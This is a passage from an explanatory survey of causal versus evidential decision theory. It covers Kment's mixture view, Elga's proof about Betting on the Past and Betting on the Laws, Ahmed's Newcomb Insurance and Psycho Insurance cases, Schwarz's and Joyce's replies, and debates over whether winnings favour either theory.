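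Kment objects that two unrelated repairs are a poor substitute for one explanation, and he gives a counterexample. A coin biased towards tails was tossed yesterday, and your credence in heads is 0.4. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You are certain of determinism, so P is true exactly when you lower your hand. Raising therefore wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a chance of 0.4, and lowering wins only if it landed tails, which has a chance of 0.6. But each act could win or lose without breaking a law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule removes nothing. If p is your credence in P, the causal calculation gives 0.6p + 0.4 for raising and 0.6p for lowering, so it wrongly favours raising.

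### Kment's mixture

Kment's own theory evaluates each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. Joyce discards every state that rules out either act. Kment discards, for each act, only the states that rule out that act, so a state in which L is true can still count. The result is a weighted average:

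U(A) = Cr(Det | ◇A) × EDT value + Cr(not Det | ◇A) × CDT value

Det is the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether you perform A, and ◇A is the proposition that they leave A possible. You calculate the EDT value assuming Det is true and the CDT value assuming it is false. In the version of Betting on the Past with a credence of 0.99 in L, raising has a value of about −0.89 and lowering about 0.89, if you are equally likely to do either when L is true. These values are close to EDT's −0.945 and 0.945.

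In most versions of Betting on the Laws, Kment's theory recommends affirming L, but he accepts that it sometimes recommends denial. In one example, exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message:

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and determines that you deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true and determines that you affirm it | 0.1 |
| L is false and leaves both acts possible | 0.3 |

To evaluate affirming, you set aside the first message. The other two have credences in the ratio 1 to 3, so the chance that L is true is one quarter. To evaluate denying, you set aside the second message, and the chance that L is false is one third. So you should deny L, even though your credence in L is 0.7. Kment thinks that this is plausible on reflection, because the possibility that makes L so probable is one in which you couldn't affirm it. Many readers may prefer the simpler rule that you should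 bet on the more probable of two propositions you can't influence. Kment replies that, in some versions of Betting on the Past, following this rule would also mean betting on a proposition that your own bet would show to be false.

The main problem with Kment's theory is that the values of your options in the standard Newcomb problem change abruptly when you become certain that the facts settle your act. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the facts make one of your acts 99.99% probable without settling it, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If you become certain that the facts settle your act, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that this shouldn't be surprising, because setting aside impossible acts makes the relevant credences jump too. But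 a causalist who takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed will not see why that last step towards determinism should matter so much.

### Why causalists cannot have both verdicts

The theories differ in the pair of verdicts they give:

| View | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Lower | Affirm |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | Raise | Denial permitted |
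| Joyce, as Kment and Schwarz report him | Raise | Deny |
| Dorr | Lower | Affirm |
| Impossible worlds or the actual-world reading | Raise | Affirm |
| Either of these, ignoring outcomes that break the laws | Lower | Affirm |
| Kment | Lower | Usually affirm |

Many causalists would like both to raise their hand and to affirm the law. Elga proves that no theory with the structure shared by EDT and standard CDT can recommend doing both in every case. The proof covers any way of supposing an act that yields consistent probabilities and gives the act probability 1.

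Elga uses two problems. In the first, you raise your hand to affirm L and keep it down to deny L. In the second, which he calls Newcomb on the Past, you receive a large prize if Q is true, where Q says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. You also receive a small bonus for keeping it down. You can't influence Q, so dominance favours keeping it down, just as it favours taking two boxes. Your credences are the same in both problems. Write the probabilities on each supposition as follows:

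| | L and Q | L, not Q | Q, not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise it | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros are there because L and Q together entail that you raise your hand, while L without Q entails that you don't. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Affirming L is better than denying it only if a > d + f.
2. Keeping your hand down is better however large the prize and however small the bonus. So the prize must be at least as probable on that supposition as on the other, which means that d ≥ a + b.
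3. Putting these together gives a > a + b + f, so b + f would have to be less than zero. No probability is negative, so this is impossible.

To affirm L, you must think L would probably be true if you raised your hand. But if L is true and your hand is up, the past must be the one that brings the prize. Raising your hand then makes the prize so probable that the small bonus can't outweigh it.

Joyce's reported verdicts don't conflict with this result, because he denies L. Dorr and Kment avoid the result by giving up the dominance argument in the second problem, as evidentialists do. Allowing impossible worlds gives a positive probability to combinations that have probability zero in Elga's table. The actual-world reading doesn't fit the template either, because what you win depends on the laws of this world as well as on the world your act would lead to.

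Elga shows that if your credence in L is above one half, no set of states in this framework can treat both the past and the law as independent of your choice. This goes further than Joyce, Williamson and Sandgren, who reject only certain sets of states. If supposing either act doesn't change the probability of Q or L, then d = a + b, e = a, and your credence in L is also a. Since d + e + f = 1, we get 2a + b + f = 1, so your credence in L can't exceed one half.

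### Fusco and McNamara

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) challenges Elga's assumption that you have the same credences in both problems. She treats the laws as a predictor of your act, like the one in Newcomb's problem. In the first problem you care only about L, and in the second, apart from the bonus, you care only about Q. Learning what the prizes are may change how likely you think you are to raise your hand, and that can change your credences about the prediction.

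Causalists already accept something like this in Gibbard and Harper's case of Death in Damascus. Death has written in his appointment book the city where he will find you, and the book is almost certainly right. As you lean towards Aleppo, you become more confident that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks better, and the reverse happens as you lean towards Damascus. If the prizes can affect your credences in this way, the probabilities in Elga's first step may differ from those in his second, so he can't combine the two inequalities.

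Fusco admits that this is a modest exception to the usual view that what you want should not affect what you believe. Many causalists have independent reasons to accept the exception. But Elga's result about act-state independence concerns a single set of credences, so a difference between the two problems does not by itself answer it. A causalist who is confident of L still needs to explain how to hold both the past and the law fixed within a single problem.

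McNamara relaxes a different assumption, that you suppose an act in the same way in every problem. Counterfactuals depend on context. If Fred steps back from the edge of a roof, we would naturally say that he would have died if he had jumped. Someone who knows that Fred isn't suicidal might answer that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. McNamara builds this flexibility into CDT. The resulting theory gives Ahmed's preferred verdict in both bets and still recommends taking two boxes in the standard Newcomb problem. It also lets people who are certain of determinism see themselves as free when they face these bets, which McNamara counts as an advantage over Joyce's approach. But the theory needs a reason for choosing one context over another that doesn't depend on already knowing which act is rational.

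## Newcomb Insurance and sure losses over two choices

Ahmed's two-stage cases don't depend on determinism, or on what would have become of the laws of nature if you had acted differently. In Newcomb Insurance, you first face Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes: the opaque box holds either $100 or nothing, depending on the forecast as before. Before you open it, you must bet on the forecast. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If T is the amount in the transparent box, the four possible plans pay:

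| | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | T + $25 | T + $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | T + $175 | T − $25 |

Taking both boxes and betting "right" yields T + $25 for certain, and taking one box and betting "wrong" yields $75 for certain. Weirich describes the transparent box as empty, which makes the difference $50. But when T is zero, CDT is indifferent between one box and two at the first stage considered alone. Even $1 in the transparent box makes CDT require taking both, and the difference is then $49.

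The two theories agree about the bet. You make it after taking your boxes, so it neither influences whether the forecast was right nor gives you evidence about it. If you are 99% confident that the forecast was right, betting "right" is worth 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 75 = $24, and betting "wrong" is worth −$24. So a causalist who takes both boxes for the usual dominance reason, and then bets sensibly, ends up with less than another pair of acts would certainly have paid.

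Ahmed targets the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its principle, roughly as Schwarz states it, is that you shouldn't choose an act that you know would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. One-boxing violates this principle. But Ahmed assumes that anyone who accepts the principle for single acts must also accept it for sequences of acts, and the causalist's sequence in Newcomb Insurance violates the principle for sequences. If he is right, causalists can't use the principle against one-boxers.

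An evidentialist doesn't collect the certain $75 either. She takes one box, becomes confident that the forecast was right, bets that it was and almost certainly leaves with $125. She could have done better, since taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong would then have paid at least $175. This is no objection to her position, because she never accepted the principle. The case is therefore a charge of inconsistency against causalists and gives little independent support to EDT.

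Weirich replies that a causalist can keep the principle for single acts and reject it for sequences. You control a single act directly but a sequence only indirectly, so an act should be compared with its alternatives, whereas a sequence is rational if each act in it is. Ahmed doubted that causalists had any motive for treating the two differently, and this difference in control is a reasonable one. But it doesn't explain why someone who can foresee the bet should ignore it while choosing boxes.

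### Seeing the bet coming

Suppose that the transparent box is empty and that a causalist knows she will bet "right" whatever she does now. Let p be her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing:

One box: 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

Both boxes: 25

CDT now recommends one box if p is above one half. She can't influence the forecast, but she can influence whether it was right, which determines her winnings. Once she decides on one box, p rises close to 1 and the decision still looks best. Deciding on both boxes is also stable, because p then falls close to 0 and one-boxing looks likely to lose her $75. CDT can therefore lead her to the poor result, but it doesn't have to.

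In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes two versions of CDT that treat such cases differently. Permissive CDT lets you choose any act that still maximises causal expected value once you have decided on it. Best-equilibrium CDT, which he favours, lets you choose only the act among these that is worth most once you have decided on it. Here that is taking one box and betting "right", which is worth $125.

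In Psycho Insurance, Ahmed's other two-stage case, you can press a button that costs you $1 if the predictor forecast that you would press it and wins you $1 if the predictor forecast that you wouldn't. You may then bet that the forecast was right. The bet wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't, so it is worth taking if you are more than 75% confident in the forecast.

| | Pressing forecast | Not pressing forecast |
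|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

For each plan that includes the bet, some plan without it does better by $0.50 whatever the forecast was. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* explains how Ahmed derives a sure loss from this. If you are more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast pressing, CDT seems to recommend pressing and then betting, which loses $0.50 either way.

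Schwarz answers that your credence should change as you deliberate. Suppose you begin 70% confident that the predictor forecast that you would press. If you become convinced that you shouldn't press, you will also become convinced that the predictor forecast that you wouldn't. He finds three stable states: deciding to press, worth −$0.50; deciding not to press, worth $0.50; and being evenly undecided, worth $0. Best-equilibrium CDT requires you not to press, which is also Ahmed's answer. Permissive CDT appears to allow the certain loss, which Schwarz counts as a reason to reject that theory.

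He also suggests a defence of permissive CDT. Suppose you have decided to press. If you hadn't pressed, you might still have believed that the predictor forecast pressing, so you would have declined the bet and lost nothing, and pressing would no longer look best. But the same reasoning undermines the decision *not* to press, because if you had pressed, you would have won $1 and declined the bet. The defence avoids the certain loss only by leaving you without a stable decision.

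### Joyce on deliberation

Neither Kment nor Schwarz reports any answer in Joyce's review to Newcomb Insurance or Psycho Insurance. But Joyce's account elsewhere of how to deliberate when your own leanings are evidence about what your acts would cause can be applied to both cases.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses Egan's Murder Lesion case. You can shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. At first, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it.

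Joyce compares acting on that figure to asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one lying face down in front of you. Noticing that shooting looks best makes you more likely to shoot, which is evidence that you have the lesion. You should act on your expected values only when they reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause, a requirement he calls Full Information. He models deliberation, following Brian Skyrms, as a repeated adjustment of your credences about your own acts. One simple rule is:

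new Cr(A) = old Cr(A) × U(A) ÷ average U

This calculation shifts values so that the worst outcome is 0, which means shooting starts at 32 and not shooting at 30. The first adjustment raises your credence that you will shoot from 0.24 to about 0.252. You also revise your credence that you have the lesion, and the process ends when that credence reaches 0.25. Without the shift, shooting is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, the same as not shooting, and Joyce concludes that you may do either. He accepts that you will regret either choice, but doesn't think this makes it irrational.

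This kind of deliberation gives different results in Newcomb Insurance depending on where you start. With p at 0.7, one box is worth 65 and both are worth 25, so you lean towards one box, p rises and you end up with $125. With p at 0.4, one box is worth only 5, so you lean the other way and end up with $25. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, notes that on Joyce's theory, what you should do in problems like this depends on how likely you initially thought each act was. Psycho Insurance works the same way, and an agent who starts 70% confident that the predictor forecast pressing will deliberate her way to a certain loss. To defend her, Joyce would still need something like Weirich's claim that a sequence is rational if each act in it is.

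He developed the account in "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems", a chapter of Ahmed's 2018 edited collection *Newcomb's Problem*. According to Spencer's review of the collection, the chapter's two main claims are that rational agents must deliberate until they reach a psychological equilibrium, and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has reached it.

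In another review of *Newcomb's Problem*, Gallow gives an example of the sort of case Joyce has to deal with. You must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is 60% reliable has poisoned the one she thought you would choose. You can pay a trivial sum to let a coin decide instead. She can't foresee how the coin lands, so it gives you an even chance of surviving, whereas people who choose for themselves survive only 40% of the time. Paying therefore seems sensible, but CDT forbids it, because in equilibrium you think each vial equally likely to be poisoned, so each looks as safe as the coin and costs nothing. Joyce says you should just pick a vial, by which he means selecting between equally good acts in a way that doesn't reflect any reason for preferring one.

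He suggests that people who want to pay are thinking of a different problem, in which you first decide whether to use the coin and, if you don't, choose a vial later. CDT does recommend paying in that problem, because your later pick would be a consequence of your present choice and is 60% likely to be the poison. Gallow can't find a good reason for CDT to treat these two problems differently, though he doesn't object to the different treatment itself. While you are deliberating, your pick is in the future in both problems and is equally likely to kill you. His objection also matters for Newcomb Insurance, where a causalist must again explain why it makes such a difference whether an act is one of your present options or something you will do later.

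### Why the best plan may not be carried out

Schwarz asks how it could be right to choose a plan as a whole but wrong to carry it out step by step. He adds to Newcomb Insurance the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that you will toss the coin but not how it will land.

If you had to choose a complete plan at the outset, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would look best only while you expected to take one box. Once you decided on that plan, you would expect an empty box, and the plan would stop looking best. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If you make the choices one at a time instead, best-equilibrium CDT arguably recommends taking one box and then betting "right", for $125.

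It seems odd that having more control should leave you worse off. Schwarz's explanation is that the extra control is a sign of worse options. Someone who controls both choices at once can't stably settle on one-boxing, so the predictor is less likely to have put $100 in the box. Whatever the box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as the other course. If the $100 is there, both are worth $125, and if it isn't, the coin plan averages $25 while the other loses $75. Causalists explain the wealth of one-boxers in the same way, so an evidentialist may not be impressed.

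The best complete plan can also start with a mistake when you don't know what you would do later. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz imagines two doors. Behind the left one is a box containing $7. Behind the right one are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever of them you would take if you went right. You expect to go left and have no idea which box you would have taken. Going right and taking the black box is therefore worth $5 in expectation, as is going right and taking the white one, so the best complete plan is to go left. But if you went right, you would take the box with $10 in it, so going left is a mistake.

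Neither explanation disposes of a case that Gallow put to Schwarz in a comment on his blog. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has foreseen which box you will end up with and left it empty. The next box in the cycle contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100. Let x be your credence that you will keep your box:

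Keep: 100x − 100

Exchange: 100x − 60

Exchanging is worth $40 more than keeping at every value of x, so CDT requires you to pay. You end up $60 poorer with an empty box, although you would have lost nothing by choosing that box in the first place and keeping it. Best-equilibrium CDT doesn't help, because keeping your box is never stable. Schwarz agrees that you have to exchange if the predictor can foresee how you resolve your indecision, and he calls the case "still worrying". The case is a better argument than either of Ahmed's, because no change in the agent's starting credences removes the loss.

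### What do winnings prove?

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz cites a betting case from Frank Arntzenius, in which EDT does worse, against Ahmed's argument that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. A Red Sox bet wins more if you will win and loses less if you will lose, so EDT always recommends it. Followers of EDT lose $0.70 a game on average, while followers of CDT, who bet on the Yankees, gain $0.70.

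Ahmed replies that a result counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her own evidence when she chooses. Someone who knows that her bet will win can foresee getting $2 if she bets on the Red Sox and only $1 if she bets on the Yankees. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging theories by the average payoff given each act, which is EDT's own standard. He admits that the test he prefers, which compares only agents who face the same box contents, begs the question against EDT.

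In his 2018 chapter, Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must be between people with equal opportunities, but disputes what an opportunity is. Causalists count as opportunities what you would have got, or might well have got, by acting differently. Ahmed counts a result as an opportunity if your confidence in it depends on what you currently intend to do. By this measure everyone facing Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities, and one-boxers do better with them. Spencer replies that, on Ahmed's definition, you could improve poor people's opportunities merely by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich. That seems a serious objection.

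Ian Wells (2019) devised a two-stage case in which EDT does worse than CDT. As Weatherson describes it, an evidentialist foresees that she will later make a choice that looks bad to her now, so she pays to restrict her later options. Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is unfair because the evidentialist and the causalist expect to make different choices later, and so have different evidence at the first stage. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, Ahmed's own argument fails too.

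Weatherson's new case is designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted your strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

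After heads, everyone should say "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which pays 44 because the demon will have predicted it. But this strategy reveals how the coin landed, so the demon also guesses heads correctly and you get only 40 after heads, for an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, and the average is 127.

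EDT would come out ahead if the prize of 400 were less than 60, but that prize is irrelevant to the decision after tails, the only decision on which the theories differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently argue from average winnings. He doesn't offer the case as a refutation of EDT.

Causalists find it harder to explain losses in a single choice. In a case that Spencer adapts from his work with Wells, you can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the box she thought you would *not* take, or in one chosen at random if she thought you would take the envelope. In Joyce's equilibrium each box is worth $50, so CDT forbids taking the envelope. Yet people who take a box almost always get nothing. Spencer argues that everyone has equal opportunities on both the causalist's definition and Ahmed's, so the causalist can't explain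 the box-takers' losses by saying they had worse options.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) likewise begins with a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it into a series of choices with a guaranteed loss. Weirich's distinction between acts and sequences may defend CDT against the extended version, but it can't defend CDT against the single-choice version.
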